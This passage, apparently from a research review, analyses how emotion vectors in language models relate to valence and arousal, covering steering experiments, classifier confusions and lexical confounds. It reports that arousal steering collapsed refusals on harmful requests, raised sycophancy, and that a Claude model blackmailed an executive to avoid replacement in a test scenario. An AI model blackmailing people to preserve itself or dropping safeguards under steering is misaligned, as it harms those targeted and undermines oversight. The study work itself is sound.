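Steering arousal also changed how often the model refused requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 87% to 5% at the highest arousal setting. On OKTest, whose requests are harmless but sound dangerous, refusals rose from 20% to 86% at the lowest setting. But at these strengths, 29% to 71% of arousal-steered responses no longer resembled the model's normal text. The effect remained, but was much smaller, at strengths where the model still worked properly. HarmBench refusals fell only from 86.5% to 82.5% at a strength of 0.10, less than a quarter of the maximum, and to 59.5% at 0.30. The effect was also smaller in Qwen3-14B, where refusals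 ranged from 67% to 95.5% even though the steering was about seven times stronger.

Raising arousal also made Llama more sycophantic. On a test of political opinions, the model agreed with the user 61% of the time with lowered arousal, 78% without steering and 84% with raised arousal. Steering along the valence axis had less consistent effects. On a survey about language research, steering in either direction reduced agreement.

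As one control, Sun and colleagues steered along nine random directions, three of them inside the plane, and report that all nine had almost no effect. The result for those three is puzzling. Any direction in the plane is a mixture of valence and arousal, so it should change refusals unless the two effects cancel, which is unlikely in all three cases.

### An explanation based on single words

Sun and colleagues propose "lexical mediation" to explain why arousal affects refusals. Llama's refusals mostly open with "I can't", and its helpful answers often open with words such as "Here". If steering along an emotional axis makes one kind of opening more likely, the rest of the response follows from that opening.

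One experiment chose 21 tokens (words or word fragments) typical of refusal or compliance and froze the scores the model gave them after the first position. Without any steering, this reduced refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%, whereas freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. When steering slightly lowered arousal, freezing the chosen tokens reduced refusals from 90% to 44%. This is strong evidence that refusals depend on these tokens, but weaker evidence about how steering works, because freezing them reduces refusals whether or not the model is steered.

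The link between the tokens and the axes is also unclear. Sun and colleagues projected the tokens' output vectors onto the plane. Refusal tokens averaged −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, while compliance tokens averaged +0.012 and about zero. The two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, but arousal had the more consistent effect on refusals. They also report that the difference points at 256° on the circumplex, which does not fit those averages because that direction would be mostly arousal.

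If the explanation is right, the success of the two axes is less surprising, because any vector that made "Here" more likely than "I can't" would reduce refusals, whether or not it had anything to do with emotion. The causal claim needs more evidence than that success. One could test it by predicting each emotion vector's effect on refusals from its two coordinates and checking whether the errors are larger than chance would produce.

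### Valence that never appears in the text

Steering changes the words a model writes, and those words become part of its input, so it can be hard to tell whether a later choice depends on the vector or on the text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated the two. They had a model write short passages about two meaningless "zones" without steering, then process the same text again with a valence vector added only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in.

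The visible text was identical in every condition, and only the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, differed. In five of seven models, positive steering clearly made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects in those five models.

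One model, OLMo-2-32B, could also use a tool to clear the steering. It used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random vectors.

These experiments show that a valence vector is enough to change choices without changing any words. They don't show that only valence matters, because Berg and Kaiser made the vector by averaging over emotions. Its positive side combines contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, and its negative side distress, frustration, weariness and dread. The positive states are mostly calm and several of the negative ones are high-arousal, so the vector probably includes some arousal too. Repeating the experiment with dread for one zone and frustration for the other would test whether specific emotions matter.

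The choice of vector also seems to matter in Qwen models. Radwan found that adding his valence axis changed the sentiment of text from Llama and Mistral models but not from Qwen or Gemma models. Berg and Kaiser found clear effects in two Qwen models with a vector they had cleaned by removing variation found in neutral text. When Khan and colleagues compared both kinds of vector in their Qwen models, the raw valence direction affected sentiment judgements less than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the cleaned one affected them more. Radwan did not clean his axis this way, which may be why it had no effect in Qwen models.

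### Preferences that valence could explain

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for specific emotions, which can reveal differences that valence and arousal would miss, but their largest experiment does not reveal any. They had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and computed a preference score for each activity. For each of 35 emotions, they measured the correlation between the emotion vector's activation on an activity and that activity's score, and how much steering with the vector changed the scores. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the two measures correlated at 0.85.

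Valence alone could produce this. Suppose that pleasant emotions average +1 on both measures and unpleasant ones average −1, with equal numbers of each, and that the scatter within each group is pure noise. If s is the standard deviation of that noise, the correlation across all emotions is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

An s of 0.42 gives a correlation of 0.85, even though only pleasantness links the two measures. Sofroniew and colleagues also chose the 35 emotions so that some correlated positively with preference and others negatively, which would help to create two groups. The correlations within pleasant emotions and within unpleasant ones would be more informative.

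Choi and Weber's steering test has a similar limitation. Its main outcome is how positive or negative human raters find the generated sentences, which cannot show whether anger and fear have different effects.

### Emotions that seem alike but act differently

A blackmail scenario provides a better test. In it, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it. Without steering, the model blackmailed him 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to zero. The two-dimensional account predicts these results, because desperation and calm are roughly opposite in both valence and arousal.

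Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues infer that valence alone does not drive the behaviour, which seems right, but valence and arousal together might. If blackmail rises only with emotions that are both unpleasant and high in arousal, then happy, sad and calm should all reduce it, and desperate should increase it.

"Nervous" does not fit this rule. Subtracting it increased blackmail, while subtracting "desperate" reduced it, even though both emotions are unpleasant and activated. With "nervous" subtracted, the model's reasoning became confident and showed few moral reservations. Sofroniew and colleagues do not report how closely the two emotions match in valence and arousal, and desperation is probably more unpleasant. That difference could explain a weaker effect from "nervous", but explaining an opposite effect would require blackmail to depend on valence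 or arousal in a much more complicated way.

Adding the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and reduced it beyond that. At a strength of 0.1, the model responded so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength often had the same result, so part of the effect may come from very high arousal in general.

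Other behaviours fit the two-dimensional account better. "Desperate", "angry" and "afraid" all made Claude harsher towards users, so anger and fear, the standard matched pair, acted alike here. "Happy", "loving" and "calm" all made it more sycophantic, which suggests that pleasantness matters more than arousal. In Llama, by contrast, more arousal meant more sycophancy, though the tests were quite different. Llama answered multiple-choice questions about opinions, while Claude replied to people with implausible beliefs.

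The most direct comparison of anger and fear involves gambling. In people, anger tends to increase risk-taking and fear tends to reduce it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered Qwen3-4B choices between a sure amount S and a gamble that pays G with probability p. They fitted the probability of gambling as

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma\big(\tau\,(pG - S) + b\big)$$

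where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's sensitivity to expected value is τ, and b is its general inclination to gamble. For a choice between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, the difference in expected value is $5 in favour of the gamble.

With no emotion induced, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. It almost never gambled when prompted to feel afraid, and gambled more when prompted to feel angry, even when the expected value was worse. Steering with emotion vectors shifted its choices in the same directions as emotions shift people's choices, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

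The prompting result is dramatic but is weak evidence about emotion vectors, because the model can reason that a frightened person would avoid the gamble. Prompts and vectors can even have opposite effects, as when a prompt to feel sad made the model slightly more averse to unknown odds, while a sadness vector made it less averse. The steering result is the relevant one. It is good evidence against the causal claim for gambling if the anger and fear vectors match in valence and arousal, but Tak and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

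The pain vector from the previous section, which led to far more photo deletions than fear or sadness vectors, is a similar case. Tagliabue and colleagues also found that steering with pain barely changed the model's accuracy on factual questions, which was 69% with steering and 68.5% without. So the vector did not simply break the model, although it may still have disrupted the model's ability to avoid harm.

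*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports that directly changing a third dimension, dominance, improved performance by 28.0% over a neutral state, compared with 16.7% for arousal and 16.0% for valence. If these figures hold up, valence and arousal leave out the dimension that improves performance most. But dominance ratings often correlate with valence, so part of the improvement could come from valence unless the dominance axis is perpendicular to the valence axis.

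The clearest next step would be to repeat the blackmail experiment with the valence and arousal components subtracted from "desperate" and "nervous". If the remainders still had opposite effects at equal strength, the causal claim would be false for blackmail. If neither remainder had an effect, the difference between the two emotions would have to come from valence and arousal.

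## What do the mistakes of emotion classifiers show?

The mistakes of emotion classifiers suggest that language models separate fear from anger better than valence and arousal alone would allow, but the evidence is limited. Several teams have trained classifiers to identify the emotion in a text from a model's activations. Few report how often their classifier confused each pair of emotions, and the labels are noisy because people often disagree about which emotion a text expresses.

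A classifier's mistakes can help test the decoding claim. If a model represented only valence and arousal, a classifier would often confuse emotions that are similar on both and rarely confuse emotions that are far apart on either. Researchers can check this without removing anything from the model.

### A confusion matrix for angry, afraid and sad

A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each answer for each true emotion. The one below uses three emotions from the invented model. Angry and afraid match on valence and arousal but differ on control, and sad is lower in arousal. Single texts scatter around their emotion's position with an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 on every axis. The classifier picks the nearest position, or chooses at random between two that are equally near.

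| True emotion | Two axes: "angry" | "afraid" | "sad" | Three axes: "angry" | "afraid" | "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | 42% | 42% | 16% | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| afraid | 42% | 42% | 16% | 22% | 66% | 12% |
| sad | 8% | 8% | 84% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

"Afraid" is the most common wrong answer for angry texts whether or not the model represents control. So if a real classifier mistakes anger for fear more often than for sadness, that doesn't show that two dimensions are enough. The rate of this mistake is better evidence, because a classifier with only valence and arousal calls angry texts "afraid" as often as it calls them "angry", while one that also has control does so only a third as often.

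In *Beyond Vision* (2025), a neural network estimated valence and arousal from 700 photographs of faces showing seven emotions, and GPT-4o-mini named the emotion from those two values alone. It was right about 31% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It correctly labelled 87% of the happy faces and 98% of the sad ones, but only 22% of the fearful ones and almost none of the rest. Reducing each face to valence and arousal could explain these errors, but so could poor estimates of the two values, since a network that classified the photographs directly did no better overall.

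### Comparing mistakes with distance

Classifiers often mistake one emotion for another more than the reverse. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects quantitative reasoning, had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the emotion in short texts. The model labelled 44% of the angry texts as disgust but rarely mislabelled the disgusted ones. A general tendency to answer "disgust" can explain this asymmetry, but the distance between the two emotions can't, because it is the same in both directions.

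If C_ij is the share of texts with emotion i that the classifier labels j, the following measure of separation largely cancels such preferences:

$$s_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{C_{ij}\,C_{ji}}{C_{ii}\,C_{jj}}$$

The separation is 0 when the classifier can only guess between the two emotions, and it grows as mistakes become rarer. In practice, one adds a small constant to each count because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the invented example, the separation between angry and afraid is 0 with two axes and 1.1 with three. The separation between angry and sad is 1.7 with two axes and 1.9 with three.

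The next step is to predict the separation of every pair from human ratings of valence (v) and arousal (a):

$$s_{ij} = \alpha\,(v_i - v_j)^2 + \beta\,(a_i - a_j)^2 + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The gaps are squared because squared distances along perpendicular axes add up, and because the odds of a mistake fall roughly exponentially with squared distance when the scatter is normally distributed. The formula has no constant term because two emotions with the same valence and arousal should have zero separation. If the two-dimensional account is right, the remainders ε are only noise. A third axis would make the remainders positive for pairs of emotions that differ along it.

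One can then test whether something else predicts the remainders, such as whether two emotions belong to different families (anger, fear, sadness and so on). Let s be the observed separation, d the separation that valence and arousal predict, and f a variable that is 1 for emotions in different families and 0 otherwise. The partial correlation between s and f, holding d fixed, is

$$r_{sf\cdot d} = \frac{r_{sf} - r_{sd}\,r_{fd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sd}^2)(1-r_{fd}^2)}}$$

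If the correlations on the right-hand side are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, in that order, the result is 0.38. Replacing f with the distance between the full emotion vectors tests whether the rest of the activation helps predict the mistakes. The families and vectors should come from texts the classifier wasn't trained on, because distances computed from its training texts would predict its mistakes almost automatically.

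An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence because it treats the 45 pairs of emotions as independent. Each of the ten emotions appears in nine pairs, so one unusual emotion affects all nine. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the emotions among the families thousands of times and counting how often the partial correlation is at least as high as the observed one.

Nobody seems to have run the whole test. Choi and Weber came closest with their map built from pairwise accuracies, but they did not examine which pairs the human ratings did not explain. They did compare the map's axes with those produced by shuffled distances. In Gemma-2-9B, the leading axis stood out at 16 of 42 layers, and they found no definite number of axes beyond that. This is what one would expect if valence mattered a lot and many smaller distinctions accounted for the rest. Their accuracies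 are probably too high, though, because they kept only the comments that the model had labelled correctly, which excludes many texts that a classifier would find hard.

### Fear with sadness, anger with disgust

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on seven Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to sort Reddit-style texts into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Accuracy rose from 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 81% in the largest, and was 74 to 77% in the Llama models, compared with 14% for random guessing.

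They then plotted the probabilities the probes assigned to the seven answers, so emotions that a probe separated poorly tended to overlap. In all four models they plotted, anger and disgust nearly coincided, while fear was grouped with sadness.

A probe that used only valence and arousal should confuse fear with anger more often than with sadness, because sadness is much lower in arousal. The plot suggests that these probes don't, but the confusion matrix is better evidence, because reducing seven probabilities to two dimensions can place emotions close together even when the probe rarely confuses them.

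The texts are a bigger problem. Another model, Qwen3-32B, assigned the labels and wrote or rewrote much of the text, including 77% of the fear examples but only 42% of the anger examples. A probe could therefore separate fear from anger partly by detecting machine-written prose. Some labels are also clearly wrong. Zhang and Zhong print one example labelled sadness that reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

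*TEMPER* also collected labels from people. Of 20 angry texts, the majority of annotators labelled 11 correctly, 3 as disgust and 2 as fear. Of 17 fearful texts, they labelled 13 correctly, 1 as disgust and none as anger. They labelled none of the 18 disgusted texts as fear, so they confused fear and disgust in only 1 of 35 texts. *TEMPER* attributes the confusion of anger with disgust to their shared negative valence and high arousal. Fear also has negative valence and high arousal, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 48% of the angry texts correctly and 44% as disgust, which leaves at most about 8% that it could have labelled as fear.

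These samples are small, and they consist of answers from people and a model, not a probe's readings of activations. Still, disgust, not fear, is the hardest emotion to tell from anger in these samples, as it is in Zhang and Zhong's plots.

Neither study provides evidence about sad and guilty, because guilt is not among their seven categories. Hollowell's groupings are also inconclusive about this pair, because guilt and low mood were separate families in Gemma, but Claude's "Despair and Shame" group covered parts of both.

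### Pairs that differ in degree

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) took 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions and trained a logistic regression to identify the emotion from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It classified 63.6% of new descriptions correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

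They also trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs, for which guessing gives 50%, and report seven of the results:

| Pair | Activations | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| afraid and terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| angry and furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| devastated and sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| sad and hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| furious and grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| angry and lonely | 98.3% | 91.7% |
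| lonely and furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

Any account predicts that a classifier will confuse near-synonyms, so the first two rows don't favour either side. Angry and lonely are both unpleasant, yet the classifier separated them as well as it separated furious from grateful. Their difference in arousal may explain some of this, but vocabulary probably explains more, because people describing loneliness tend to mention being alone, and word frequencies by themselves were enough to reach 91.7%.

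Angry and afraid are not among the seven pairs. Since afraid and terrified were the hardest of the 45 pairs to separate, the classifier must have separated angry from afraid more than 60.3% of the time. This rules out guessing, but a small difference in valence or arousal could produce 61%.

Accuracy also depended on the classifier. On the same activations, assigning each description to the emotion with the nearest average activation was only 52.1% accurate, worse than counting words. More training data also helped, raising accuracy from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. A mistake may therefore mean only that the classifier failed to find a distinction that the activations contain.

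### High accuracy without a list of mistakes

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on twelve prompts that each evoke an emotion without naming it. In the prompt for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment. In the others, a coworker has taken credit for the user's work ("angry"), the user's dog has died ("sad"), or the user has forgotten their mother's birthday ("guilty"), among other situations. They measured how closely Claude's activations just before its reply matched each of the twelve vectors. The activations for each prompt generally matched the vector for that prompt's emotion.

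This result would be hard to explain if "angry" and "afraid" measured the same two quantities. It is also the only direct evidence from a probe on "sad" and "guilty". But each emotion had only one prompt, so the vectors could be responding to burglary and bereavement as much as to fear and sadness.

Their larger test used dialogues that opened with a description of a character's emotion. A logistic regression classified that emotion from activations on the character's speech. There were 15 possible emotions, so guessing would give 6.7% accuracy.

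| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| writes a story | 76.0% |
| discusses other people | 82.6% |

If a classifier can distinguish only m groups among 15 equally common emotions and must guess within each group, its accuracy is at most m/15. Distinguishing only the four quadrants of the valence–arousal plane would therefore give at most 27%, and reaching 82.6% requires at least 13 groups. A plane could hold 13 distinguishable groups if texts expressing the same emotion lay very close together on it, but that seems unlikely for real text.

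However, the probe may not have detected emotion at all. It did better when characters hid their emotion than when they expressed it, which suggests it used traces of the opening passage. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the natural documents that most activated the probe had little emotional content, and warned that it may have overfitted to its training data.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, measured how well single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B separated each emotion from all the others. The share of neurons with an AUC above 0.9 was 98% for sadness and 97% for surprise, but only 48% for fear, the outlier. Because the test compared each emotion with all the others together, it doesn't show which emotions fear resembles.

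Nearly every neuron appeared to detect sadness, which is also surprising. Reichman and colleagues scored each neuron by its highest activation on any token, so longer texts had more chances to produce a high score. In Zhang and Zhong's corpus, sad texts were the longest, with a median of 27 words, and surprised texts were the shortest, with a median of 12. If the sentences Reichman and colleagues used followed the same pattern, text length alone could produce much of this result.

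The same team trained probes on human-written texts in five languages, and their results show how unreliable a single accuracy score can be. On one set of English tweets, probe accuracy was 55% in base Llama and 11% in the tuned version. The tuned model is very unlikely to have lost the distinction between joy and anger, so the probe probably failed.

### Disagreement in the labels

Many of these studies, including those by Sun, Choi and Khan and their colleagues, take their texts from a single collection of Reddit comments. As Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues describe in *GoEmotions* (2020), three people labelled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. At least two people agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) counted the different labels on 6,567 of the comments; 22% had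 just one, and 24% had four or more. A classifier scored against a single label will often lose points for an answer that one of the annotators also gave.

The disagreements follow patterns. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found that some of the GoEmotions annotators tended to choose neighbouring labels together, such as fear and nervousness or sadness and grief, while others kept them apart. These habits varied between pairs of labels, so they do not only reflect some annotators choosing more labels overall.

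In BRIGHTER, another collection, Öhman and colleagues measured how often the same annotator gave a text two emotions, compared with the rate expected if the emotions were independent. Anger and sadness occurred together 1.46 times as often as expected, fear and sadness 1.27 times, and anger and fear 1.17 times. Relative to this baseline, fear occurred with sadness more than with anger, as in Zhang and Zhong's plots. A probe with this pattern of mistakes may have learned it from texts that express two emotions at once, which would not require a third axis. The distance test should therefore include these human rates as another predictor, or use only texts for which every annotator chose the same single emotion.

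People also disagreed about twice as much over whether fear was present as over whether anger was (0.457 versus 0.222, where 1 is an even split). This disagreement could explain some of a probe's difficulty with fear.

The direction of a mistake can depend on the dataset. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT-4's labels with people's. In one dataset, GPT-4 labeled 260 texts sad that people had labeled angry, and only 27 texts angry that people had labeled sad. In GoEmotions, the second kind of mistake was more common, though the two counts were closer.

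Uneven numbers of examples also create false patterns. If a collection has nine angry texts for every frightened one, a classifier with no information can score 90% by always answering "angry". It then mistakes every frightened text for an angry one and never makes the opposite mistake. Choi and Weber had between 101 and 2,212 usable comments per emotion in Gemma, so they used equal numbers for each pair. Readers of a published confusion matrix should check for a similar correction.

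### Close vectors that respond to different words

Hollowell found that similar emotion vectors usually respond to the same tokens, with the correlation of 0.907 mentioned earlier. This suggests that, on average, a model confuses emotions with similar vectors, but the exceptions matter here, so vector similarity can't replace a classifier. He used 723 documents that strongly activated the vectors. The correlation stayed near 0.89 when he removed differences between whole documents and, separately, when he removed the most extreme tokens.

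The exceptions were mostly near-synonyms for unpleasant, low-arousal emotions. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction, but they tend to be active on different tokens. This is possible because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If activations vary equally in every direction, the two scores also correlate at 0.9. But if the variance is ten times as large along the direction in which the vectors differ as along the one they share, the correlation is only

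$$\frac{0.95 - 10 \times 0.05}{0.95 + 10 \times 0.05} \approx 0.31$$

Near-synonyms have almost the same valence and arousal, so if their vectors measured only these, they should be active on the same tokens. They often aren't, which is some evidence that the vectors carry further information, although this could be more about the writer's choice of words than the emotion the text expresses. This difference in activity also means that a high cosine similarity between "angry" and "afraid" would not show that a classifier has to confuse them.

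## Could the remaining information be about words and topics?

Some of the remaining information is probably about words and topics. Frightened characters tend to face threats and have pounding hearts, while angry ones tend to face insults and slam doors. A direction that separates "afraid" from "angry" might only detect which of these a text mentions. Researchers have good evidence that the vectors do not just detect the emotion words themselves, but have not ruled out that the vectors detect the vocabulary and situations that usually accompany each emotion.

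If this explanation is right, it would support the claim that valence and arousal are the only emotional content of the vectors and the rest is about language and events. That claim is weaker than the decoding claim, which would still be false because valence and arousal identify emotions less accurately than the whole vector does.

### Why removing valence and arousal cannot settle this

If the third number in the invented five-emotion model were a count of words about offence minus a count of words about danger, instead of control, the earlier results would be the same. Residualization wouldn't remove this number, because it doesn't correlate with valence or arousal, and a classifier could still use it to distinguish angry from afraid after valence and arousal were removed. Steering with what remains might also change behaviour, because it would make words about danger or offence more likely,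 and the rest of the text would follow from them.

Barenholtz tested how well vocabulary alone identifies a story's emotion, using 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5-7B had written with the prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' fixed vectors, without using a language model. Emotion directions computed from these averages correctly classified 41 to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. Directions computed from the emotions' names alone correctly classified 28 to 33%.

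Language models often do better than this baseline, so the result doesn't show that they rely on vocabulary alone. But 45% accuracy among 12 emotions after removing valence and arousal would not show much about emotion concepts by itself. The accuracy would also need to be higher than that of word vectors put through the same removal.

### Shared topics and a banned word

Giving every emotion the same topics removes each topic's average effect, but this works less well if a topic suits one emotion better than another. The 100 topics include a neighbour who wants to install a fence and an employee who learns that a junior colleague earns more. Many of the topics already contain a grievance, but few involve physical danger, so a writer who needs a frightened character often has to invent a threat.

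The story prompt also bans the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. Hollowell read 300 stories and found none that used the name or its obvious variants. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%, which would still allow up to about 2,000 of the 205,200 stories. The check did not cover synonyms. Claude seems to have followed the instruction much better than Qwen did. In the collection of Qwen texts that Barenholtz used, 493 of 1,300 had to be removed, almost all because they named the emotion.

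The ban on naming the emotion may even strengthen the other cues. Under the prompt, the writer must convey the emotion through behaviour, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings, which encourages details such as pounding hearts and slammed doors. Barenholtz points out that one of the published stories for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. The story never names desperation, but many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts.

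The result is similar for human writing. Barenholtz removed every Reddit comment in GoEmotions that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the collection. The average AUC of the word-vector directions fell only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81. Banning the names of emotions therefore removes little of the lexical signal.

### What neutral text can remove

Sofroniew and colleagues cleaned their vectors by computing the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and projecting out enough of them to explain half the variance. Their main findings also held without this step, and they say some confounds from the stories probably remain.

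For Gemma, Hollowell used 500 such dialogues on the same 100 topics as the stories. The projection removed 18% of the vectors' variance. This helps control for ordinary variation, such as whether a text is about housing or work, but it can only remove directions along which neutral text varies a lot. Emotionless questions and answers rarely mention trembling hands or intruders, so the projection leaves most of the information about such vocabulary in the vectors.

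A stronger version would use vivid texts about danger and conflict in which nobody feels much, such as a safety manual or a court summary. Projecting out the directions derived from those texts would remove more of the information about vocabulary, but it might also remove some of the information about emotion if the model represents danger and fear along similar directions.

### Where the vectors peak

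Another check is to run the vectors on text not written for the experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in large collections of documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the emotion that vector represents. Hollowell repeated the search in Gemma with 47,274 documents and recorded the token on which each vector activated most strongly.

Of the emotion vectors, 52.6% peaked on a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". The full share of misleading peaks may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining words fitted the emotion. In a comparison with 200 random directions, 51.5% of the emotion vectors peaked on such tokens, against 66.0% of the random directions. Much of the problem is therefore common to extreme activations in general.

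For 36 emotions, the top token was a digit in an anonymised name, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", but the passage around it was emotional. Hollowell notes earlier evidence that transformers partly summarise sentiment at punctuation and names, so these peaks may reflect how the model stores information. But a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised", which looks like an error.

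The vectors are not keyword detectors. Only 148 of the 3,420 top documents (20 for each emotion) contained the emotion's name, and the peak landed on that word in 9 of those 148 (6.1%). That rate is still far above chance. The documents for which Hollowell stored every token average about 1,150 tokens, so if the name appeared once, a randomly placed peak would land on it less than 0.1% of the time.

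Typical vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hollowell found that the 320 top passages for 16 fear-related vectors had only 72 distinct peaks, often on words for bodily reactions. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell says the whole family behaves like "a single racing-heart detector" at these extremes.

This might favour the two-dimensional account, because a racing heart is a sign of high arousal and can accompany anger or excitement as well as fear. Counting how many top passages the fear and anger vectors share would be useful. If they shared almost none, the vectors would be separating the two emotions in natural text, though perhaps through different bodily clichés. The prompt's request for physical sensations may also explain the racing hearts.

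### From one corpus to another

If a probe learns the vocabulary of one collection of texts, it should do worse on another that expresses the same emotions differently. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this in six versions of Llama and Gemma models, using 80 statements with explicit emotion words and 96 short scenes without them. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the scenes for the study. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a small urn stands across from a woman's seat.

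Probes trained and tested on the scenes distinguished among eight emotions with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with almost 1.00 for the explicit statements. Training on the statements and testing on the scenes gave 0.81 to 0.94, and the reverse gave 0.92 to 0.96. Keeman concludes that the models do not merely spot keywords, which seems right. But a word like "urn" is also a strong clue to grief, and the study has no baseline that averages word vectors.

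These scores also say less about anger and fear than they appear to. The eight emotions include terror and rage. Suppose that a probe separates every other pair perfectly but can only guess between these two. If the AUC is the average over emotions of each one against the rest, terror and rage each score

$$\frac{6}{7}\times 1 + \frac{1}{7}\times 0.5 \approx 0.93$$

and the other six score 1, for an average of 0.98. All the scores for training on one set and testing on the other are below that. The models may well have separated terror from rage across the two sets, but only the result for that pair could show it.

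Keeman also wrote each emotion's scenes in three topic areas (for grief, these were bereavement, a ruined career and a breakup) and tested whether scenes of the same emotion resembled each other across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. With four scenes per topic area, the tests had only about a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so this is not good evidence that topic matters more than emotion. But in four of the six models, activations grouped more by the set a text came from than by its emotion.

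*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) expands this approach to 480 items, with two levels of intensity and vivid stories without emotion, which are a good control for dramatic writing. To test for a third dimension, one would also want fear and anger items that readers rate as equal in valence and arousal.

### Changing one number

The best evidence against a purely lexical explanation comes from prompts that keep almost every word the same. In the earlier Tylenol example, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg. In early layers of Claude, the "terrified" vector responded about equally to both doses. In later layers it rose for the dangerous dose, most sharply on the last token before Claude's reply. The digit 8 is not frightening alone, so the model must have combined it with the drug and the unit.

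Other prompts in the same study gave similar results. Early layers responded to an emotion word in much the same way whether a user reported feeling that emotion or not feeling it, but by the late layers the response was close to zero when the user reported not feeling it. Activation of the "happy" vector stayed higher through an identically worded passage about a couple's anniversary party when their marriage had been going well rather than badly. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot be used to test the dosage prompts, and suggests that tests like these and steering are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

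But these prompts mainly change how good or bad a situation is. A model that represents only valence and arousal could also distinguish an overdose from a safe dose, because the overdose is worse and more alarming. So the prompts show that the model uses more than vocabulary to represent something like valence, but they don't show whether it also does so to distinguish fear from anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues came close to testing this with 16 passages in which one person feels one emotion and another person feels a different one. When the text later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion vector became active again in the later layers, even on a word as neutral as "her". One could adapt this to a matched pair of passages. In one version, a stranger is following Anna and a colleague has cheated Beth. In the other, the names are swapped. Both versions contain the same words and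 events, so the average of their word vectors would be identical. If the "afraid" vector were more active than the "angry" vector on a later mention of Anna in the first version and less active in the second, neither vocabulary nor topic could explain the difference.

### Changing the recipe

The extraction procedure can also introduce confounds. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 21 emotion categories in 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, Jeong listed the distances between all pairs of emotions, then compared the lists by rank correlation, which is 1 when two models order the pairs identically. Among the tuned versions of five of the six model families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong used the same passages for every model, so the passages' vocabulary could explain part of this agreement.

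Agreement was much lower when Jeong kept the model and changed the procedure:

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight choices in the story-writing procedure | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Numerical precision only | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight choices include the layer, the token position and the number of stories. These figures are a good reason not to compare the geometry of two studies that used different procedures. They are weaker evidence that emotion geometry is unstable, because the vectors may have been very noisy. In the precision comparison, the model wrote ten stories from each of five templates but always chose its most likely next token. Each template should therefore have produced the same story ten times, so each vector may be based on only five distinct stories. Coarser rounding can change an early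 word and, as a result, the rest of the story.

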